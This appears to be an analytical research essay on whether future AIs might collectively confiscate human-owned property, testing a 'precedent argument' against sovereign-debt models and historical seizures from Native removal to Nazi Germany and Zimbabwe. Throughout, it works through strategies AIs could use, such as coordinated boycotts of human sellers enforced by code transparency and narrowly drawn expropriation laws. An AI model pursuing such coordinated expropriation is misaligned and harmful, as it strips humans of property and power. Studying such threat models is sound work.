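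The bias could have a slower effect through trade. Laurito and colleagues suggest that if autonomous AIs did much of the buying and selling, their preferences might gradually push humans to the margins of the economy. Fewer AIs would then trade with humans, so fewer would lose anything if humans lost their property.

A more relevant experiment would give AI agents property and let them vote on whether to confiscate a group's holdings. Researchers could vary whether the victims were humans, older models or agents with an arbitrary label, and whether later votes could target the voters themselves. If agents confiscated from humans but kept investing as before, they would be acting as if their own property were safe. Lower investment after humans lost everything would support the argument that confiscation sets a precedent.

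### Selling to an AI before the raid

Even a clear line might not make a raid profitable if humans could sell their property to AIs first. Economists have studied a similar problem with foreign debt, where a government may want its citizens to repay each other but not foreigners. In *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, Broner, Martin and Ventura show that, contrary to the usual assumption, foreigners may lend even when they cannot punish a default, if they can resell the debt.

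In their simplest model, people in a debtor country have little income today and more tomorrow, while people in a creditor country have the opposite. Suppose the debtors receive 80 today and 120 tomorrow. They would like to borrow 20 and repay it tomorrow, so they could spend 100 each day. But their government would then rather let them keep the 20 than make them repay foreigners.

The foreigners can avoid the loss by selling their bonds to citizens of the debtor country before the government decides. Once citizens hold the bonds, refusing to enforce them would only move money from some citizens to others. The government in the model prefers to avoid the inequality this would create, so it enforces the debts.

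The citizens would be better off as a group if nobody bought the bonds. But a citizen who buys a bond for 5 and later collects 20 gains 15. Other citizens would offer more, until the price reached 20. The foreigners would then get their money back even though nobody wanted to repay them.

The same reasoning could help human owners. Suppose 100 AIs plan to seize a human's shares, worth 100 in total, and divide them equally, so each expects to gain 1. An AI that secretly bought the shares for 60 would gain 40, because the rule would protect them once an AI owned them. That AI would do better buying at any price below 99 than waiting, and competition from other buyers could push the price closer to 100.

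This means the objection to the precedent argument partly undermines itself. The more securely AIs protected each other's property, the more an AI would pay to buy something from a human. If every human sold before AIs took their property, a rule that let AIs take only from humans would leave AIs much less to take.

### When selling would fail

AIs could block this escape by agreeing not to buy. The result in Broner and colleagues depends on many buyers acting separately. If all the citizens in the model decide together, they never buy back their own debts, and the foreigners get nothing. If some citizens form a bloc and the others have too little money to buy all the bonds at full value, the price, as a fraction of full value, falls to the square root of the share they could afford at full value. The price would be 90% of full value if the independent buyers could afford 81% of the bonds,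 and 50% if they could afford only 25%.

The formula would not apply exactly to land or company shares, but coordination among AIs would have the same general effect. AIs that could read each other's code might enforce a boycott of human sellers by using programs that punished any AI that bought from humans. This transparency would then harm humans even if AIs could trust each other without it.

How much humans own would also matter. Suppose all wealth is worth five years of economic output. If humans own 1% of it, AIs could buy their share for about 5% of one year's output. If humans own half, their share would be worth two and a half years of output, far more than AIs could pay for with goods during a short rush to sell. Humans would then have to accept low prices or start selling much earlier.

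AIs might also announce before the sales that they would not protect anything bought from a human. In the simplest model, a government that can make this threat destroys all lending. But Broner and colleagues consider a country where citizens use debts to insure each other against bad luck. Foreigners there can sell their claims to citizens, so the government can avoid paying foreigners only by cancelling everyone's claims.

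Suppose honouring all debts would leave each citizen with 100, while cancelling them would leave the lucky half with 190 and the unlucky half with 50. Cancelling raises the average to 120, but someone who values each doubling of income equally would prefer a guaranteed 100, so the government would honour the debts. If luck mattered less, so that cancelling would leave the lucky half with 160 and the unlucky half with 80, the government would cancel them.

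AIs would face a similar choice if they refused to protect anything that had once belonged to humans. Most land and many companies would have had human owners at some point, so the rule would also threaten the property of many AIs. They could avoid this by cancelling only purchases made after a recent date. Humans who had sold before that date would keep the payment if they had put it in a safe form.

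Expectations could also close the market. Broner and colleagues imagine debtors who differ only in their names, Dupont or Dupond. If lenders expect the government to enforce only the Duponts' debts, nobody lends to the Duponds, so there are no Dupond debts for the government to leave unenforced. In the model, this outcome disappears if the government even slightly prefers to enforce debts. AIs might lack that preference when the seller was human. They could also block transfers from humans once they had decided on a raid.

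### What humans could take in payment

The foreigners in the model receive goods that they consume at once. Humans who sold a house or a company would usually want something lasting in return. If they accepted money, shares or a promise of future income, they would still own property that AIs could cancel. A sale would help only if the payment was harder to take, or less worth taking, than what they sold.

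Some payments would meet that condition. AIs couldn't easily take back a medical treatment or an education. They would have little use for stored food, although the land under the warehouse might be valuable. But people cannot buy decades of food and care in advance, and most would also want to leave something to their children.

A human could instead ask one AI to promise another AI to supply the human for life. Breaking the promise would then violate a contract between AIs, which even a norm that excluded humans might protect. But the two AIs could agree to cancel the contract and split what the supplies would have cost. The human would be safe only if the second AI stood to lose more than its share of the savings. For example, it might have a large deposit with a third AI that it would forfeit if the supplies stopped, or a profitable business selling such guarantees to other AIs. Obsolete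 AIs might buy the same guarantees for their own retirement, and a broken promise to a human would then alarm them more.

The market might give some warning of a raid. If two bonds were identical except that one could pay only humans and the other only AIs, a growing difference in price would suggest that investors expected humans to lose their protection. Human owners who noticed could sell their other assets while AIs were still buying. But those sales would leave AIs as the only owners of companies they had once shared with humans, which would make the line between the two groups' property clearer.

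## Societies that protected insiders' property and took outsiders'

Critics of the precedent argument point to past societies that firmly protected their own members' property while taking outsiders'. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything, and that some of those who did harmed themselves. The most important question for the precedent argument is whether the takers' own property became less safe afterwards.

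### A rule for dividing other people's land

According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, Thomas Johnson bought land in what is now Illinois and Indiana from the Piankeshaw people in the 1770s. The US government later acquired the same land and sold it to William M'Intosh in 1818, and Johnson's heirs sued him. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh, even though he accepted that the land had rightfully belonged to the Piankeshaw when they sold it.

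Marshall based the decision on a rule the European powers had adopted among themselves. They all wanted land in America, and to avoid wars over it they agreed that discovery gave a government title against every other European government. Only that government could acquire the land from its inhabitants, by purchase or conquest. Native nations kept a right to occupy their land but could not pass full ownership to anyone else. This closely resembles the discriminating norm that critics expect from AIs, since the strong parties decided who could take which land and the owners had no say.

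The colonists' own titles stayed safe for a long time. Charles II wanted Maine, but its proprietors sold it to Massachusetts and he did not dare to contest the sale. In the Carolinas, the crown bought out the proprietors who were willing to sell, while Lord Carteret, who was not, kept his land until the American Revolution. Almost every title in the colonies came from a royal grant of land that Native people still occupied, so questioning the rule that allowed these grants would have endangered the settlers' farms. Marshall gave this as a reason why courts could not question it. The takers' own property can therefore come to depend on a seizure, which gives them a reason to defend it.

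The rule was less successful at keeping the peace. France and Britain both accepted that discovery gave title, but disagreed about how far each country's discoveries extended and fought what Marshall called "a long and bloody war" over it. AIs that agreed to divide human property could have similar disputes about who had claimed what, unless they used a lottery or another method whose result they couldn't dispute.

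The decision also shows how insiders can stop outsiders from selling early to escape a seizure. The government was the only lawful buyer, so Native owners could not look for a better price. In 1779 Virginia had annulled deeds that private buyers already held. Marshall added that someone who bought land under a Native nation's laws depended on that nation to protect the title. The law did not protect the purchase claimed by Johnson's heirs, even though they belonged to the protected class.

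Native nations had more protection while they were strong. In 1763 the British crown forbade colonists to buy or settle land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. Chief Justice John Marshall later explained that the crown restrained its settlers to keep the peace, because the nations there were too powerful and brave to ignore.

Marshall thought that conquerors normally leave private property alone, because the two peoples eventually become one and a conqueror who mistreats his new subjects puts his own power at risk. This agrees with Assadi's view that integration protects the weaker side. But Marshall made an exception for Native Americans, whom he described as warlike hunters that settlers could neither absorb nor govern. The Cherokee did not fit that description, but they also lost their land.

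### The removal of the Cherokee

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native nations with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land. Under some pressure, they would trade most of the rest for tools and training, and the United States would recognise their borders around the land they kept. Jackson abandoned this approach and supported removing the eastern nations altogether.

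By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some wealthy families owned plantations worked by slaves. Settlers still moved onto their land, especially after the discovery of gold in 1829. Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee country, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Supreme Court under John Marshall ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but Georgia still gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died.

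The Cherokee lost their land because of their ancestry and nationality, after they adopted many of the economic and legal practices of the people who took it. This is a serious problem for the idea that joining the stronger side's system will protect the weaker side. Assadi could answer that the Cherokee were still a separate nation with its own territory, so the line between insiders and outsiders was very clear.

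Assadi, writing as guive, argues that Indian removal was irrational even from a selfish point of view. In his account, Jackson broke federal treaties because of racist ideology and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. He adds that other tribes then trusted American offers less, which made the Indian Wars worse. If he is right, the case is weak evidence of what a coldly rational AI would do.

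The Seminole in Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and the United States spent over $30 million on the war and lost about 1,500 soldiers. But other Native nations kept signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, often because they had no better choice. Removal also opened large areas of cotton land in Alabama and Mississippi, and Assadi doesn't estimate whether the United States lost more than it gained.

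Native nations that could still fight may have made their land harder to take, but that doesn't support the precedent argument, which requires the takers to fear for their own property. There is little sign that white farmers in Georgia planted less because they thought the state might take their land next, and many of them had entered the state's lottery for Native land.

The settlers may have been acting rationally. A settler who moved in early stood to gain a farm, while the whole country shared the damage to future negotiations. An AI might face the same temptation. Assadi thinks the United States should have policed the settlers, but Filan replied that the country would have had a hard time policing Jackson.

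### Gold miners and slaveholders

Insiders can create such a rule even without a government to enforce it. When the California gold rush began in 1848, most of the gold was on federal land and the United States had no law for sharing it out. Miners met in their camps, limited the size of each claim, required owners to keep working it, and settled disputes among themselves. These rules worked well enough that Congress accepted them in 1866.

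American miners often drove out Mexicans, Chileans and Chinese, and Native Californians suffered far worse violence. In 1850 California imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners, more than many could pay. It repealed the tax the next year, partly because merchants complained of losing customers. A new tax in 1852 started at $3 a month and fell mainly on Chinese miners.

In *People v. Hall* (1854), the California Supreme Court overturned a white man's murder conviction because it depended on Chinese witnesses. State law already barred Black and Native people from testifying against white people, and the court interpreted the law to cover Chinese people too. Courts later applied a similar bar in civil cases. A Chinese miner with a valid claim might therefore be unable to prove in court that a white man had stolen it.

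The merchants' complaints fit Hanson's view that trade gives insiders a reason to protect outsiders, but the protection was brief. The exclusion spread from one group of outsiders to another, but not to white American miners, who had more to fear from ordinary claim jumpers than from exclusion.

American slavery was more extreme and lasted more than two centuries. White citizens could own land, borrow against it and sue anyone who took it, while the law treated most Black people as property. A Virginia law of 1662 gave children the status of their mothers, so ancestry marked who could be enslaved. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court used the constitutional protection of property to defend slaveholders' ownership of people.

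Abraham Lincoln made a version of the precedent argument in a private note, usually dated to 1854. He wrote that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, then by the same rule he may be enslaved by the first person he meets with fairer skin, and that if the reason is superior intellect, he may be enslaved by anyone cleverer. An AI that expected cleverer successors would have reason to worry about a rule based on intellect.

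The argument was a poor prediction, though. Slaveholders did not enslave white people with darker skin or less education. The free people most at risk of enslavement were Black Americans. Kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, and in 1859 Arkansas passed a law ordering free Black residents to leave the state. A rule that named the victims' ancestry was enough to justify slavery, so slaveholders did not need a general principle about skin color or intellect.

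Slaveholders eventually lost what they had counted as property. By 1860 the market value of enslaved people was about $3 billion, and after the Civil War their former owners received no compensation. They had lost the war to other white Americans, many of whom hated slavery or did not want to compete with it. A rule that excludes humans could also break down if AIs disagreed about it strongly enough to fight, but AIs would need their own reason to take the humans' side.

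### Two kinds of law in Nazi Germany

Ernst Fraenkel's *The Dual State* (1941) described how secure property and lawless seizure coexisted in Nazi Germany. Fraenkel was a Jewish lawyer who could keep practising in Berlin after 1933 because he had served in the First World War. He distinguished a "normative state", which generally followed its own laws, from a "prerogative state", in which the police and the Nazi Party could do as they liked. The prerogative state could take over any matter by calling it political, but it usually left business alone.

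Courts in Nazi Germany often protected ordinary owners, even when their opponents invoked Nazi slogans. One man who grazed his sheep in someone else's woods cited the slogan that the common good comes before private gain. A local official agreed with him, but a higher court upheld the landowner's rights. In 1936 Germany's highest court ruled that the national broadcaster could not play a company's records without paying for them, because doing so would amount to expropriation.

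Jewish owners also had some protection at first. Fraenkel explained that because they were still part of the economy, lawless attacks on them would have disrupted it. In 1935 the highest Prussian administrative court still upheld their freedom to trade. In 1936, in a dispute over a film contract, Germany's highest court treated being Jewish as equivalent to illness or death. In 1938 a Berlin court denied Jewish tenants the usual protection against eviction, although no statute had taken it away. Fraenkel wrote that once the regime had driven Jews out of economic life, it could remove all their legal protection without harming the economy.

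The dispossession of German Jews resembles the danger that human owners would face. German Jews belonged to the same society and property system as other Germans. They had enjoyed full legal equality since 1871, and they owned and ran major companies. Their legal protection weakened as the economy came to depend on them less. The main difference is that other Germans deliberately forced them out of work, while humans would become idle because AIs could do everything better.

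Jewish owners who sold their businesses did not save most of their wealth either. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum distinguishes a "voluntary" phase, in which owners under pressure sold very cheaply, from a forced phase that began in autumn 1938. Sellers who remained in Germany could then lose the proceeds. According to EHRI, a Holocaust research project, banks froze Jewish accounts from 1939, and from November 1941 anyone deported beyond the Reich automatically lost whatever was left.

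In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) used data on 655 companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange to measure how much the expulsion of Jewish managers harmed German companies. In 1932, people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of the senior positions. These managers held board positions in about five other companies on average, compared with two for other managers. Despite these ties, virtually all of them had lost their positions by 1938.

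After 1933, share prices fell by about 10% at the average company that had employed Jewish managers, compared with companies that had employed none. The share prices had still not recovered in 1943. Dividends and returns on assets fell too. Huber and colleagues estimate that the expulsion of Jewish managers reduced the combined market value of the listed companies by 1.8% of Germany's national income.

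Most of this loss seems to have come from losing skilled people. Share prices fell only at companies where Jewish managers had accounted for a large part of the university-educated management or of the connections to other companies. Huber and colleagues also looked for damage to companies that had employed no Jewish managers but were in the same regions and industries. They found a small negative effect that was not statistically significant.

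Companies that the public regarded as Jewish lost value after 1935. By 1943, non-Jews had taken over all of them and their value had recovered. Investors apparently did not expect the new owners to have their companies taken too. This supports the critics' view that property becomes safe again once it belongs to the protected class. However, wartime controls on share prices make the 1943 figures harder to interpret. The study also compares companies with each other, so it would miss any fear that lowered all share prices equally.

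AIs that robbed idle humans would lose no skilled workers, so the main deterrent would be the AIs' fear for their own property. Huber and colleagues could not clearly detect this effect.

### How far the lawlessness spread

Fraenkel expected permanent martial law to harm the majority eventually. *Review of "The Dual State"* (Guradze, 1942) describes how the emergency decree of February 1933 grew in scope. The decree named Communists as the enemy, and judges at first refused to apply it to anyone else. But the regime soon used it against the churches, socialists, liberals and even conservatives, and judges gradually allowed this.

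Some of these people lost property or income. Fraenkel cites a law that let ministers stop a disabled worker's pension for acts hostile to the state, including acts committed before the law existed. The industrialist Fritz Thyssen was an early supporter of Hitler, but after Thyssen broke with him, the regime confiscated his companies and other property, according to Defense Media Network. Outside Germany, the occupiers also took property from Poles, as a chapter in a US Holocaust Memorial Museum collection describes.

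Most industrialists avoided this by cooperating. German History in Documents and Images describes an understanding that the structure of the economy would stay the same as long as industry helped Germany rearm. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, go further and argue that companies kept plenty of freedom over production and investment, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract even in war projects. The historian Peter Hayes calls such claims half-truths because they draw attention away from the state's growing intervention in business.

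This disagreement matters because an owner can lose control of property while still legally owning it. If AIs kept their shares but had to run their companies as a dominant coalition wished, their property would be less valuable even though nobody had confiscated it. But on either account, a cooperative non-Jewish owner was far safer than a Jewish one. The greatest danger to such an owner's property came from the war the regime started.

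### Zimbabwe after 2000

Zimbabwe is the best example of a seizure that spread. In 2000, about 4,000 white farmers owned much of the country's best farmland. Colonial governments had taken land from Black Zimbabweans and reserved about half the country for whites, so most of the population had good reason to think the distribution unjust. Starting that year, supporters of Robert Mugabe's government occupied white-owned farms and the state took them over, mostly without paying for the land. A 2005 constitutional amendment transferred the seized land to the state and barred the former owners from challenging the seizures in court.

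The main victims were singled out by race, but Black Zimbabweans soon had reason to worry about their own property. Many people who received land got permits or leases that officials could cancel, and banks were reluctant to accept these as security for loans. Some had to leave when people with more political power wanted their farms. In 2005 the government demolished informal housing and markets in the cities. The United Nations estimated that about 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both. The central bank later took foreign currency from private accounts to pay the government's bills.

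The economy shrank by more than 40% between 1999 and 2008. The seizures directly caused part of this, because the white farmers had grown many of the country's exports and employed hundreds of thousands of workers. Drought and money printing also did great damage, so we can't tell from the fall in output how much people cut investment because they feared their property would be taken next. The same ruthless government might also have demolished the housing even if it had never seized a farm.

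Still, the case shows how seizing human property could also make AIs' property less secure. The government brought the land under its own control, rather than simply transferring ownership from white people to Black people, and weakened the courts' power to protect anyone on it. If AIs took human land in the same way, the rights of the AIs that received it could depend on whoever controlled the allocation.

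Under colonial rule in Zimbabwe, white farmers benefited from a property system that favoured their race. It protected them for decades, but it also made their ownership look like the result of racial power. After power changed hands, later rulers used this to justify taking the farms. An AI that expected its group to lose power one day might prefer a rule that had never depended on group membership.

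### Conquerors who took less than everything

Assadi points out that many conquerors left a good deal of property alone. After the Spanish conquest of Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and cities such as Tlaxcala kept some of their land. In India, some royal houses kept their lands and titles throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British left. Assadi also told Filan a story in which the Mongols planned to empty conquered China and turn it into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

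These examples are broadly right, but several of them concern ruling families. Ordinary people in Mexico often did much worse, since Spanish settlers received the right to demand labour and tribute from whole communities. The conquerors also had practical reasons for restraint. Assadi explained that the Spanish found it easier to govern Mexico through a king people already accepted, and the Mongols spared people who could pay taxes. AIs that needed neither human officials nor human work would not have these reasons to spare humans.

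Assadi doesn't mention British India, which provides some evidence for the precedent argument. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company took over several princely states, including some whose rulers had died without a natural heir. In 1856 it took the large kingdom of Awadh. These annexations alarmed other rulers and landholders, and helped cause the rebellion of 1857. After defeating the rebellion, Britain promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states.

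In this case, people who saw others lose their property did fear being next, and the annexing power changed its policy. But the princes were outsiders, and some could raise armies. The annexations gave landowners in Britain no reason to fear for their estates. The closest parallel to the princes among AIs would be a weaker group that believed it was an outsider but was still strong enough to rebel.

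Filan objected that stronger groups have often taken part of a weaker group's property and sometimes profited. Assadi agreed that Jefferson's plan would have been profitable, though he did not call it just. He also thought that humans who fought AIs, or denied them all rights, might keep something, but less than they were due. The history of partial seizures is therefore somewhat reassuring about human survival, but much less so about human property.

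Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to rational total expropriation. British settlers arrived in 1803 and found Aboriginal people who had lived in isolation for thousands of years and had far simpler technology. The colonists treated the land as the crown's to give away, and the settlers' title to their new farms stayed secure. Violence grew into a war in the 1820s, and the government moved most of the Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, where many died.

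Assadi overstates the case in saying that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the surviving groups and persuaded many of them to give up fighting. The governor, George Arthur, later called it a fatal error not to have made a treaty when the colony began. The settlers needed an agreement much less than the Tasmanians did, which explains the lack of one better than any inability to negotiate.

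Assadi stressed that the difference in technology was enormous and that the two sides had never shared a property system. Filan pointed out that AIs would presumably get that far ahead of humans one day. Assadi agreed, but expected AIs and humans to have shared a property system for a very long time by then. If so, the German case is more relevant than the Tasmanian one.

### What separates the cases

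The table compares the main seizures. "Insiders" means the people whose property the rule was supposed to protect.

| Case | Who lost property, and what marked them | Insiders' property | Whether the taking spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial North America | Native nations, by ancestry and nationality | Secure, apart from wars between the powers | To more Native nations |
| Georgia | Cherokee, by ancestry and nationality | Secure | To more Native nations |
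| Californian goldfields | Foreign and Native miners, by nationality and race | Fairly secure under camp rules | From one excluded group to another |
| American slavery | Black people, by ancestry | Secure until the Civil War | To some free Black people |
| Nazi Germany | Jews, by ancestry | Mostly secure for owners who cooperated | To political opponents and occupied peoples |
| Zimbabwe | White farmers, by race | Insecure | Probably to Black citizens |
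| Tasmania | Aboriginal people, by ancestry | Secure | Not to settlers |

In most of these cases, the takers' own property stayed safe for a long time, which counts against the claim that taking from one group soon makes everyone afraid. Seizures did spread, but mostly to people who were already outsiders or nearly so. A seizure of human property would therefore most threaten AIs that others could plausibly group with humans, such as digital copies of people.

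Insiders seem to be safer when the label used to pick out outsiders can't easily be applied to them. A white Georgian could not become Cherokee, but the Nazi police could call almost anyone an enemy of the state. Even ancestry left some doubt about who was an outsider. Many early Nazi measures covered anyone with one Jewish grandparent, as Huber and colleagues note, so they included Christians who had never thought of themselves as Jewish. The line between humans and AIs is more like ancestry than like a political label, which should worry human owners.

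The risk to insiders also depends on how the property is taken. Georgia's lottery gave each winner a title that the ordinary courts would protect. The Nazi police and the Zimbabwean government had powers they could also use against other people. AIs could reduce their own risk by transferring human property through one narrow law and then restoring the usual rules. They would have much more to fear from a seizure that required a permanent force able to override the courts.

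### How far history can guide the forecast

All of these outsiders differed somewhat from humans living on their investments. Most could do work that others wanted. Slaveholders wanted Black people's labour, so they had a reason to keep Black people alive but also a reason to deny them freedom. German companies lost money when they dismissed skilled managers. Nobody would have a reason to enslave humans who did no work, but AIs could also do without those humans and lose nothing.

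People who seized outsiders' property had feelings that AIs may lack. Racial hatred made some seizures worse than self-interest would have, and Assadi is right that an AI without such hatred might see no point in such seizures. Yet sympathy restrained people and helped to end slavery. AIs with neither feeling would base their decisions more on gain and risk, which would help human owners if taking their property were dangerous to AIs and harm them if it were safe.

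Many victims of conquest had never belonged to the takers' legal system, so those cases can't test whether a shared system protects its weaker members. The German case is a better test because the victims did share a legal system with the takers, and it delayed the loss of their property but didn't prevent it. But one country under an extreme ideology is too little evidence for a general rule, and many unpopular minorities in other countries have kept their property.

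Famous seizures are also a biased sample. Suppose that on 100 occasions a powerful group could have robbed a weaker one. On 80 of them, robbery would have frightened the powerful group's own members, so its leaders didn't do it. On the other 20 it was safe, and they went ahead. A historian who studied only those 20 robberies would find that the robbers' own property stayed secure every time, and might conclude that fear of precedent hardly mattered, even though it had prevented 80 others. To find out how often this fear prevents robbery, researchers would have to study groups that were rich, weak and easy to identify but kept their property, and work out why nobody took it.
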